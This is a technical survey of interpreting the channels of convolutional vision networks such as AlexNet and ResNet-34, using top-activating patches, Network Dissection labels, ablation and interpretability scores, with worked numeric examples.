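| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 21 |

Colour falls from 63% of the described channels in the first layer to 6% in the fifth, and objects rise from 4% to 59%. The largest increase in objects comes between the second and third layers. The two object channels in the first layer call for caution, since AlexNet's first receptive fields are only 11 pixels wide. When raters judged whether the descriptions fitted most of a channel's patches, only half the votes were positive for these two channels, compared with 90% for the object channels in the fifth layer.

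The raters also judged the labels that Network Dissection assigned automatically. Only 37% of the votes were positive in the first layer, compared with 71% in the fifth. The labels come from a list of 1,197 concepts, which includes 584 objects and 468 scenes but only 47 textures and 11 colours, and has no category for single edges or corners. Automatic labels are therefore least reliable in early layers, where the features are simplest.

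Two reasonable labels sometimes place the same channel at different levels of meaning. The program labelled one fourth-layer channel a "crosswalk" detector, while people described it as responding to horizontal lines. People labelled another channel "windows", while the program labelled it as a chequered texture. The counts of objects and textures in each layer depend on which label is used, so the exact proportions are less certain than the overall trend.

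### The choice of images

La Rosa and colleagues found the most specialised labels at the top of the activation range, so most channels are probably less specific than their top 60 or 100 images suggest. This affects deep layers more, because a label like "wheel" is less accurate if the channel also responds weakly to vaguely round things, while an edge channel's weaker responses may only mean fainter edges.

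It is also unclear whether single channels are the right thing to look at. In the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random weighted sums of units had top examples as consistent as those of single units. Zhou, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of all of them, using a rotation that preserves the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts that Network Dissection could match fell by 80%. Classification accuracy barely changed. After the later layers were retrained, it was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% for a network retrained without the rotation.

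Single channels are thus special in this network, at least for the concepts in the program's list. But for some concepts, such as heads, the top patches of a random mixture of channels also looked highly consistent. Only a comparison across the whole dataset showed that the mixture matched heads less well than the best single channel did.

### The training task

The training task has little effect on which images the early layers respond to most, but a large one in later layers. Zhou and colleagues ran a mixture of object and scene photographs through two networks, one trained on objects and the other on scenes, and recorded the 100 images with the highest average activation in each layer. At the second pooling layer, 55% of these images came from ImageNet for the object network and 47% for the scene network. At the last hidden layer, the figures were 78% and 24%.

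Zhou, Bau and colleagues extended the comparison to networks trained without human labels, nearly all with AlexNet's architecture. The training tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs and predicting the sound that went with a picture. These networks developed many channels for textures but relatively few for objects. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no channels for colour, because its input had no colour. Whole objects therefore appear in the last layers when recognising them helps with the task, not simply because the network is deep.

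A channel's preferred stimulus can also change when the task changes. After Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an object network on scenes, 139 of the 256 channels in the fifth layer kept their labels. Two that had detected dogs came to detect horses and cows, and one that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. The old and new concepts often shared a shape, colour or texture, which suggests that the channels kept part of their original pattern.

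### Are these channels object detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to calling such channels detectors. They recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. One unit in the sixth layer, where every unit's receptive field covers the whole image, looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies because 59 of its top 60 images showed one. But the collection contained 1,241 photographs of monarchs. The other 1,182 were spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all.

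Lowering the threshold includes more monarch butterflies but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the greatest informedness, which is the share of monarch images above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The highest informedness was 0.82, but about 99% of the images above that threshold did not show a monarch.

This last figure depends as much on the collection as on the unit, because only 0.17% of the photographs show monarch butterflies. Even a detector that found all 1,241 and wrongly accepted 1% of the rest would produce about 7,200 false alarms, so 85% of its detections would be wrong. The share of butterflies missed at the strict threshold is stronger evidence against the label, because it does not depend on how rare butterflies are. In the three layers that Gale and colleagues examined, no unit responded more strongly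 to over 8% of a class's images than to every image from other classes.

The best case for detectors comes from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which studied the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on 365 classes of scene. Channel 150 responded to aeroplanes, even though the training labels included airfields and runways but not aeroplanes. A threshold on this channel alone separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and on everything else) of 85.6%.

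This result is compatible with that of Gale and colleagues. If the channel classified 85.6% of both aeroplanes and other images correctly, and it was shown one photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would detect an average of 1.7 of the two aeroplanes along with 144 other images. Only about 1% of its detections would be correct. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this because it gives the two groups equal weight. The channel's response provides some information about whether an image shows an aeroplane, but not enough to find aeroplanes in a large collection on its own.

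Bau and colleagues also tested whether the network uses such channels. The four channels that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they set these channels to zero, the accuracy for telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important channels lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Similar experiments in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) explain why an earlier study had found selective channels unimportant. That study measured the network's overall performance, which can hide a large loss for a single class.

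Gale and colleagues accept that removing a selective unit harms some classes more than others, but they think a unit can have this effect by responding to features only weakly related to the object. They also concede that whether to call such a unit a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. In practice, if the butterfly unit is extremely active, the photograph almost certainly shows a monarch butterfly, but a photograph of a monarch butterfly usually does not make the unit extremely active. Top patches cannot show this because they come only from the images that activated the unit most.

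### Simple features in late layers

More recent work supports the idea that complex features appear late, but shows that simple ones persist. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from the layer just before the classification layer of a ResNet-50. Each feature was a direction in the space of activations rather than a single channel. For every feature, they measured how well a linear readout could recover it from each earlier layer. They counted a feature as simple if it was easy to recover from the start and complex if it was available only at the end.

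The features in the last layer ranged from simple to complex. Simple features responded to colours such as those of grass and sky, to lines, and to blurred backgrounds, while complex ones responded to parts and structured shapes, such as ears. Fel and colleagues found that simple features tend to reach the last layer through the network's shortcut connections, while the convolutions build the complex ones step by step. The simple features also tended to matter more for the network's decisions. Rafegas and colleagues similarly found that about a fifth of the deeper channels in VGG-M remain selective for colour, although that network has no shortcuts. A display that shows only faces and wheels for the last layer therefore leaves out features that the network relies on heavily.

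The increase in complexity also need not be visible in the filters. Some newer networks, such as ConvNeXt, apply each spatial filter to a single channel and mix the channels in a separate step. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on a finding by Babaiee and colleagues that the spatial filters in such networks follow the same few patterns regardless of depth, architecture or training data. Replacing the learned filters with idealised versions gave almost as good results. The more complex preferences of later layers must therefore come mainly from how these networks combine their channels.

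Adjacent layers can also be hard to tell apart. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features. It traces a path from features for animals facing left or right to features for dogs' fur and lower bodies, a progression like the one Zeiler and Fergus described. But two neighbouring blocks of layers on this path detect very similar features, so features change more gradually than a list with one type per layer suggests.

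Size may matter as well as depth. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that respond alike in independently trained language and vision models, built on transformers rather than convolutional networks. The number of these shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has only about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%. The shared units became more selective in larger models, while the growing majority remained less selective. If convolutional networks behave the same way, the clearest sets of patches become less typical of a network as it gets larger, and a random selection of channels, like the one Zeiler and Fergus displayed, gives a fairer picture than the best examples.

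## Preferred stimuli in ResNet-34 with and without shortcuts

Kobayashi and Shouno used preferred stimuli to find out whether a residual network develops features like those of the visual cortex. They compared ResNet-34 with PlainNet-34, the same network without shortcut connections, after both had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. For the first pooling layer and convolutional layers 3 and 7, they showed the top 16 patches from the validation set (11, 27 and 59 pixels wide) and the mean preferred stimulus images.

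A network without shortcuts is a natural control, but it also learns less well. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, the 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 25.0% on ImageNet with shortcuts and 28.5% without. The network without shortcuts also made more errors on its training images. Any difference between the two networks' features may therefore come from poorer training rather than directly from the missing shortcuts.

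### Virtual filters

The patches show what excites a channel but not how the network computes its response. For the second convolutional layer, Kobayashi and Shouno therefore also drew *virtual filters*. A virtual filter keeps only the strongest weight from each of a second-layer filter's 64 sheets and uses it to weight the corresponding first-layer filter:

$$
V_c=\sum_{m=1}^{64}\hat w_{c,m}\,F_m ,
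$$

where $F_m$ is the first-layer filter of channel $m$ and $\hat w_{c,m}$ is the strongest weight in sheet $m$ of second-layer channel $c$. Since each $F_m$ is a colour picture of 7 × 7 pixels, so is $V_c$, and it is much easier to interpret than 576 separate weights.

The virtual filter is only an approximation, because it discards the positions of the weights. Suppose the sheet for channel $m$ has a weight of 1 on the left and −0.9 on the right. The unit then responds when channel $m$ is active on the left but not on the right, as it might be at the end of a line. The virtual filter shows only $F_m$, as if the unit responded to any edge of that kind. It is also too small, since its 7 × 7 pixels cover less than 14% of a second-layer unit's receptive field of 19 × 19 pixels.

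Like the multiplied weights that Voss and colleagues examined, the formula leaves out ReLU and max pooling, so contributions can cancel. If a unit gives equal weight to two first-layer filters for opposite polarities of the same edge, its virtual filter is blank, although the unit responds strongly to either polarity. A virtual filter is therefore most convincing when the unit's top patches show the same pattern.

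### Orientation and opposing colours

Kobayashi and Shouno report two kinds of unit in ResNet-34 that also occur in the visual cortex. An *orientation-selective* unit responds to an edge or bar within a limited range of angles, like the simple cells of Hubel and Wiesel. A *double-opponent* colour unit is excited by one colour and inhibited by another in one part of its field, and these effects reverse in another part. For example, red may excite it and green inhibit it on the left, while the reverse holds on the right. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) describes the usual test for such cells, which is whether they respond strongly to colour patterns but weakly or not at all to a uniform colour.

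Top patches cannot fully establish double opponency, because they show only what excites a unit. Let $R$ and $G$ be the amounts of red and green in the left ($L$) and right ($R$) halves of a patch, and compare two units before any final ReLU:

$$
f=(R_L-G_L)-(R_R-G_R),\qquad
h=\max(0,R_L-G_L)+\max(0,G_R-R_R).
$$

| Patch | $f$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red on the left, green on the right | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform red | 0 | 1 |
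| White on the left, black on the right | 0 | 0 |
| Green on the left, red on the right | −2 | 0 |

Both units prefer red on the left and green on the right, so their top patches would look alike. But only $f$ is double-opponent, since $h$ responds to uniform red and its response never falls below zero. Harris and colleagues similarly argue, about earlier work on colour in convolutional networks, that calling a unit opponent requires knowing what inhibits it as well as what excites it. The filter's weights show this in the first layer, but in layers 3 and 7 we have to test the unit with further stimuli, such as patches of uniform colour.

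Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 networks and classified their units automatically, rather than by eye, using tuning curves, which record a unit's response as the pattern or colour varies. When they narrowed the second layer to a few channels, almost all the units there became opponent in both space and colour. Without this bottleneck, the layers were not so clearly specialised. In an earlier study, *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), randomly shuffling the input's colour channels removed colour opponency but left spatial opponency intact. Double-opponent units therefore do not require shortcuts, and those in ResNet-34 probably result more from the statistics of colour photographs than from shortcuts.

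Kobayashi and Shouno judged selectivity by eye from a small number of channels. This shows that such patterns occur, but not how common they are or how sharply the units are tuned. They also compared the patches with images synthesised by activation maximisation, and concede that both methods are less informative about the higher layers.

### The same channel in successive layers

One channel of ResNet-34 kept a similar preference from layer to layer. Shortcuts can produce this because they add channels by number. If $x_c$ is channel $c$ at the start of a block and $F_c(x)$ is what the block's two convolutions contribute to it, the output is

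$$
y_c=\max\big(0,\;x_c+F_c(x)\big).
$$

The first pooling layer feeds the first block, layer 3 ends that block, and layer 7 ends the third block. All three layers have 64 channels, so channel $c$ of layer 7 contains channel $c$ of the pooling layer plus one term added by each of the three blocks.

How well the preference survives depends on the size of those terms. Suppose three patches give $x_c$ the values 8, 5 and 1. If a block adds −1, 1 and 2, the results are 7, 6 and 3, and the ranking is unchanged. If it adds 0, 1 and 9, the results are 8, 6 and 10, and the weakest patch becomes the strongest. More generally, if the added terms are uncorrelated with $x_c$ and with each other, and we ignore ReLU, the correlation between the channel's activations at the pooling layer and at layer 7 is

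$$
\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+3\sigma_F^2}},
$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of $x_c$ and of each added term. This gives 0.76 if the added terms vary half as much as $x_c$ and 0.5 if they vary equally. He and colleagues found that the convolutional layers of residual networks generally had smaller responses than those of plain networks, which favours a lasting preference, but they measured this on the small images of CIFAR-10.

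In PlainNet-34, channel 19 of layer 3 has no fixed relation to channel 19 of layer 7. Reordering the 64 channels of either layer does not change the network's outputs if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. There are about $10^{89}$ such orders for each layer. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) explains that the shortcut in a residual network forces the layers it connects to share one order. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) adds that the channels inside a block can still be reordered independently, so even in ResNet-34 the channel numbers of layer 2 have no fixed relation to those of layer 3.

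Kobayashi and Shouno's comparison of same-numbered channels across the layers of PlainNet-34 is a weak control, because a later layer may have a similar channel under a different number. A better control would match each channel with the most similar one in the later layer, using correlated activations or shared top images, and then compare how close the matches are in ResNet-34 and PlainNet-34.

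Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) had already tried something similar in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, displaying the top nine patches for channels of ResNet-50 after successive blocks. Of four randomly chosen channels in the first stage, one hardly changed, while another went from slightly curved lines to loops and tighter curves. A third showed nothing recognisable after the first block but parallel lines after the next two. In an example they picked for its clarity, from the last stage, one of the top nine patches showed a tandem bicycle after the first block, six did after the second, and all nine did after the third.

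For comparison, Chu and colleagues matched channels in the fourth and fifth layers of AlexNet by their top images. Few pairs shared more than one image, and few showed such clear refinement. This supports a role for shortcuts, although AlexNet differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. Chu and colleagues did not compare channels across stages, where the number of channels doubles and the shortcut contains a convolution that mixes them.

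Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, offer a theory of why preferences last within a stage. They argue that the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature and later blocks refine it. This would explain why removing one layer from a trained residual network usually does little harm, whereas removing any layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. Greff et al. ran 5,000 photographs through ResNet-50 and found that the average difference between a block's estimate and the final feature was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and that the spread of these differences shrank from block to block.

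The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it seems. If the stage's final output is taken as the final feature, the difference between it and any block's output is the sum of what the later blocks add. This sum has fewer terms after each block, so the spread would shrink even if the blocks added unrelated random numbers. An average difference near zero isn't conclusive either, because two unrelated channels can have the same average.

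Longon (2024) later tested individual channels of ResNet-18 more directly in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*. Longon synthesised one image for what enters a block through the shortcut and another for what the block's convolutions add, then measured how strongly each excited the channel after the addition. The *mix ratio* is the activation for the first image divided by that for the second. Activations of 12 and 4 give a ratio of 3, which means the incoming feature mostly passes through. Activations of 1 and 10 give a ratio of 0.1, which means the block has largely overwritten the incoming feature.

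Channels of both kinds were common in most blocks with a plain shortcut, and many others were mixtures. Where the incoming feature passed through, the block's weights for that channel tended to be smaller, as the formula for $y_c$ suggests. But overwriting dominated in the blocks that reduce the size of the map, and in the network's last block every channel had a ratio below 0.25, although that block's shortcut is a plain addition. The lasting preference that Kobayashi and Shouno found is therefore possible in some channels, but it is not a general rule for residual networks. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) also concludes that residual networks both form new features, mainly in early layers, and refine existing ones, mainly in later layers.

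A mixed channel may respond to the same pattern at two sizes. In a follow-up, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) found that about 18% of the channels in each of two blocks (23 and 46 channels) met simple criteria for this. The shortcut supplied the smaller version of the pattern and the convolutions supplied the larger one. Replacing these channels' activations with their averages reduced accuracy on enlarged photographs slightly but consistently more than expected from the loss on ordinary ones. Longon suggests training networks with and without shortcuts to see whether shortcuts are responsible for this effect. ResNet-34 and PlainNet-34 would be a suitable pair.

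Shortcuts may also make a residual network as a whole less like the visual cortex, even if some of its units resemble cortical cells. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, used brain scans of three people looking at photographs to find which visual area best predicted each unit's activation, and also predicted brain activity from the units. Their score is high if early layers match early visual areas and later layers match higher ones. It was 0.42 for AlexNet but only 0.14 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.59 when they predicted one person's brain activity from another's. Nonaka and colleagues suggest that shortcuts carry simple features into later layers, so those layers still resemble early visual areas. Finding orientation-selective units in the early layers of ResNet-34 does not show whether its layers match the visual areas in order.

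### Channels that never respond

In the first layer of ResNet-34, 13 of the 64 channels output zero for every validation image. PlainNet-34 had only two such inactive channels. Kobayashi and Shouno put noise into them and measured the change in validation loss:

| Channels with noise | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| All 13 inactive channels of ResNet-34 | 1.27 |
| One random channel of ResNet-34 | 0.024 |
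| Both inactive channels of PlainNet-34 | almost none |

If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, an increase of 1.27 means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct class fell to 28% of its former value. An increase of 0.024 means that it fell by about 2%. Kobayashi and Shouno conclude that later layers use the inactive channels.

Alternatively, the shortcuts may carry the noise forward. If an inactive channel contains noise $n$, the first block adds it to $F_c(x)$, which is what the block computes for that channel, and outputs $\max(0,\,n+F_c(x))$ instead of $\max(0,\,F_c(x))$. The following shortcuts pass this noisy output on.

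In PlainNet-34, noise in an inactive channel can reach later layers only through the weights applied to that channel. While their input is zero, training makes no useful corrections to these weights, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually reduces them. With He and colleagues' initial training settings, 20,000 steps would shrink such a weight to about 14% of its original value. It is therefore unsurprising that noise in such channels does little harm in a plain network.

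The two explanations are partly compatible. Noise carried forward would be harmless if no later layer used those channels, so the large increase in loss suggests that some do. But a channel that is zero for every image carries no information about any particular image, so these layers may be using features that the blocks have added to the empty channels rather than anything from the first layer.

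Inactive channels also occur in networks other than Kobayashi and Shouno's, and removing them does no harm, even though adding noise to them can. *DeepTracker* (2018) describes two inactive first-layer filters in a ResNet-50. Setting their weights to zero did not affect performance, while zeroing other, randomly chosen filters caused a few thousand more errors. *CRAFT* (2023) found that a large fraction of the first-layer filters in a widely used face-recognition ResNet were inactive, and that setting them to zero left the output unchanged.

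Comparing the two networks, or inactive with active channels, is not fair with these numbers because noise in 13 channels should do more damage than noise in two or one. If the effects added up, each inactive channel of ResNet-34 would account for about 0.10 of the increase, four times the figure for the random channel. But an active channel varies from image to image anyway, so later layers may tolerate noise there better than in a channel that was always zero. The counts of 13 and two inactive channels also come from only one network of each kind, and other starting weights might have produced different counts.

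A better control would add the same noise to 13 active channels of ResNet-34 and to two of its inactive ones. To find out how the noise raises the loss, one could subtract it from the first block's shortcut while leaving it in the input to the convolutions. If the loss returned to normal, the noise carried by the shortcut was responsible. Setting the same 13 channels to zero after the first block, without adding noise, would show whether later layers depend on what that block has added to those channels.

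## Units with several preferences, and tests of a proposed label

If we call a channel a dog detector because its top patches show dogs, we are predicting how it will respond to images we haven't examined. The prediction can be wrong in two ways. The channel may also respond to something unrelated to dogs, which would make it *polysemantic*. Or it may be responding not to dogs but to something else the patches share, such as shaggy fur or a lawn in the background.

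Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give an example of a shared property. They trained networks in which one axis of a layer's activations had to line up with a chosen concept, such as "airplane". In an early layer, the "airplane" axis represented white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis represented warm colours. If every white or grey object on a blue background in an image collection had been an aeroplane, the "airplane" axis would have looked like an aeroplane detector from its top patches.

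### Precision and recall of a label

Suppose that a channel's top nine patches all show dogs. The collection has 50,000 photographs, and 6,000 of them contain a dog. The channel exceeds half its maximum activation for 2,000 photographs, but only 600 of these (30%) show dogs. The precision of the label "dog" is the share of photographs above the threshold that contain a dog, and its recall is the share of dog photographs that lie above the threshold:

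$$
\text{precision}=\frac{600}{2{,}000}=30\%,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{600}{6{,}000}=10\%.
$$

Both numbers depend heavily on the threshold:

| Photographs counted | Number | With dogs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top nine | 9 | 9 | 100% | 0.15% |
| Above 90% of the maximum | 40 | 36 | 90% | 0.6% |
| Above half the maximum | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 10% |

Dogs make up 12% of the collection, so even at the lowest threshold they appear 2.5 times as often as they would by chance. The label is therefore partly right, but it doesn't explain the other 1,400 photographs. If 1,100 of these show cats, bears or shaggy rugs, the label "fur" has a precision of 85% and is probably closer to what activates the channel. If those 1,100 show car wheels instead, the channel is polysemantic, which the top nine patches did not show.

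Some popular measures of selectivity hide low recall. One of them, which Gale and colleagues criticise for this reason, compares the mean activation $\mu_A$ for a class with the mean $\mu_{\neg A}$ for everything else:

$$
\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}.
$$

Suppose a channel outputs 10 for one in ten dog photographs, 10 for one in 300 other photographs, and zero for the rest. Its mean output is 1 for dog photographs and 0.033 for the others, so the index is 0.94 out of a possible 1, even though the channel outputs zero for 90% of the dog photographs.

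### Four tests, from weaker to stronger

**Predicting new activations.** Someone who knows only the label guesses which new photographs will push the channel's activation above the threshold, and a program counts the correct guesses. The test is most useful if the photographs separate the rival explanations. For instance, hairless dogs and shaggy rugs help separate a response to dogs from a response to fur. The test measures how well the label predicts the channel's response to images like those in the collection, but it can't separate properties that always occur together there.

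**Editing or covering the feature.** If covering the dog lowers the activation from 12 to 2, something about the dog matters in that photograph. If painting only the fur a smooth brown lowers it to 3, most of the effect comes from the fur. An edit can therefore separate causes that occur together in every photograph, but, as in occlusion mapping, the altered area may itself affect the channel.

**Generating images of the concept.** A text-to-image model can produce images that the collection lacks, such as a dog carved from smooth stone or a piece of fur without an animal. High activations for many such images show that the concept is enough to excite the channel. But the model may put a lawn behind every dog, so someone has to check the images for other features that recur with the concept. Generated images may also excite the channel along a different path through the network from real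 ones, as Geirhos and colleagues found for images synthesised by optimisation.

**Removing the channel.** The first three tests concern what excites the channel. Setting its output to zero tests whether the later layers use it. If the network then confuses more dogs with other things, it was relying on the channel. If its recognition of dogs doesn't change, the channel may still detect dogs, because the network may barely use that information or may get it from other channels too. As Chen and colleagues point out, a unit that activates for a concept need not carry most of the network's information about it. Removal also can't show which feature the channel detects, since losing a fur channel would make the network worse at recognizing dogs too.

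### What happens when channels are removed

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes a channel that responds to beds in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on bedrooms by 15 percentage points and on youth hostels by 23. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the channels in the layer, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

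The last figure is less impressive than the others because it is for the worst of 365 classes, each with only 200 test photographs. Suppose removing a channel turned 5% of a class's answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, purely by chance. The accuracy of a typical class would then change by about 2 points, but the worst class would lose about 7. Drops of 23 and 50 points are much larger, and they occur in the classes one would expect from the patches.

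Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2020 study by choosing the important channels on training images and measuring the damage on other images. For "ski resort", they also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the 20 most important of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. The network still told ski resorts from other scenes with 77.7% accuracy, 3.7 percentage points less than before, but its accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. Channels that mattered to many classes also tended to match nameable concepts better than channels that mattered to one class or none.

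Removing channels gives more direct evidence about their label in a network that generates pictures, because one can see what disappears. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues removed 20 channels that matched trees. More than half of the tree pixels vanished, other objects stayed, and the network drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door channels added doors to buildings but not to trees or the sky, so the channels' effect depended on the surrounding picture.

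### Network Dissection and its overlap score

Nobody can label every channel of a large network by hand. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the automatic labels that have already come up several times. The program enlarges a channel's activation map to the size of the photograph and marks the positions whose activations are among the top 0.5% for the whole dataset. It then compares the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that people have outlined for a concept, using the intersection over union:

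$$
\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum_x|M(x)\cap L(x)|}{\sum_x|M(x)\cup L(x)|}.
$$

The sums run over all photographs with labels of the relevant kind. If the channel marks 100,000 pixels, dogs cover 400,000, and 50,000 pixels belong to both areas, the score is 50,000/450,000, or 0.11. A channel counts as a detector if its score is above 0.04. With these areas, 20,000 shared pixels would be enough, although 80% of the marked area would lie outside any dog. The program also reports only the best label when several pass, which hides polysemantic channels.

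*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) finds the method's story impressive but not its details. Even the best examples score only about 0.30, few channels exceed 0.04, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel. The 0.5% cutoff explains part of this, because a perfect detector of something that covers 5% of all pixels can score at most 0.5/5, or 0.1. Every pixel is assigned one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers 9% of the pixels and can score at most 0.055. The aeroplane channel in the 2020 study scored only 0.09, yet its balanced accuracy for aeroplanes was high. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a label, though a score slightly above 0.04 is also weak evidence for it.

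When Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Part of this order may reflect the number of channels, since ResNet-152 has 2,048 in that layer and AlexNet has 256. Widening AlexNet's layer to 768 channels increased the number of concepts, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added little more. Batch normalisation considerably reduced the number of concepts without reducing accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes features easier to mix across channels during training.

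### Are larger models easier to understand?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger networks have clearer units, as they might because they have more units to divide among the features. They used Borowski and colleagues' task of choosing between two photographs. The nine models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

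With real photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Their accuracy was no higher for any other model than for InceptionV1, the oldest, and was slightly lower for the two newest designs (ConvNeXt and the vision transformer). Accuracy fell sharply for both models tested when Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but took the two photographs from the 99th percentile instead of the extreme ends of the unit's range. Units that were easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy.

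They defend the harder version as fair because the activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images that might indicate a different kind of behaviour. This support is weaker than it seems, because the activations for dogs and for wheels in the invented example could overlap enough to form a single smooth curve. The drop in accuracy may therefore come partly from second preferences that the reference images do not show.

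In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two images look. For a photograph $q$, let $d(q)$ be its average similarity to the unit's strongest images minus its average similarity to the weakest. The probability of choosing the strongly activating photograph $q^+$ over the weakly activating $q^-$ is then

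$$
p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(d(q^+)-d(q^-))}},
$$

where $\alpha$ brings the program's confidence into line with people's. The average of $p$ over 20 pairs is the unit's machine interpretability score. Its correlation with the human results was 0.80 for single units, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows. The score also worked as a forecast. For two networks, the program picked 42 units each that it expected to be easiest and hardest, and 236 new participants found them so.

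The program could then cover 835 models and more than 70 million units, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6, whereas the study of nine models had found no such relation for real photographs. The larger sample is more convincing here because nine models are too few to reveal a moderate correlation. The study of nine models also found no general effect of a layer's depth, while the larger study found that scores mostly rise with depth after an early dip.

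The score measures how alike a unit's extreme images look, so it can be high when the obvious label is wrong. A fur channel and a dog channel with the same top images would get the same score. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depend on colour. The network's average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple colours and shapes and later replaces them with features that are harder to recognise, in which case a more useful feature can have a lower score.

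### Descriptions written by programs

Newer programs write a description in words instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) normally gives each unit one description, but its program can also keep several of the best candidates if they differ enough in meaning. One channel of a ResNet-50 received labels for polka dots and for metal textures, both mainly black and white. Having several labels does not show whether the channel is polysemantic or simply responds to fine black-and-white contrast, which polka dots and shiny metal share.

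How well a description seems to fit depends on the scoring method. In the invented example, "dog" scores 100% on the top nine patches and 30% on all images above half the maximum. Other methods score the overlap between the channel's activation and outlined regions. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a search that joins concepts with logical operators and keeps the combinations with the highest overlap. Since the search starts from single concepts, the best score never falls as combinations get longer. The 1,197 concepts of Network Dissection form over 700,000 pairs joined by "or" alone, and some will fit a channel by luck, so the score is informative only on photographs that the search did not use.

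Work in which one language model describes the units of another has run into similar problems. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a follow-up study that questioned whether such descriptions are correct. Having a program use the description to predict activations on new images, across the whole range of activation, is a stricter test than checking whether the description fits the top images.

### Splitting one unit into several meanings

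If a unit's top images fall into groups, one can label each group separately. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) took the top 100 images of a unit that responded to apples and to sports, with three further images of net-like patterns. The method groups images by the distance between their activations in the whole layer, and found a separate direction for each of two concepts. The number of concepts depends on the chosen distance threshold, and a larger threshold merges the clusters.

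*PURE* (2024) split the top 100 images of each of 2,048 units in a ResNet into two clusters and measured how much more alike the images within a cluster were. The improvement was especially large for a few hundred units, which suggests that these are polysemantic. However, some improvement is inevitable even when there is only one group. For example, cutting a row of evenly spaced points in half reduces the variance within each half by 75%. A unit with three meanings can also show little improvement when the method allows only two clusters, as happened with unit 1177.

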